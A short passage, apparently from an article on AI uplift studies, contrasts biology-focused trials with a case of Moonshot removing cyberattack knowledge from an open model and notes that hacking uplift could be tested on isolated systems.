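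Every study described here concerns biology, but the clearest recent case of a developer removing knowledge from a leading open model, Moonshot's, concerned cyberattacks. Hacking would be easier to test this way because participants could work on realistic but isolated computer systems, so the trial would measure the task itself rather than a harmless stand-in.
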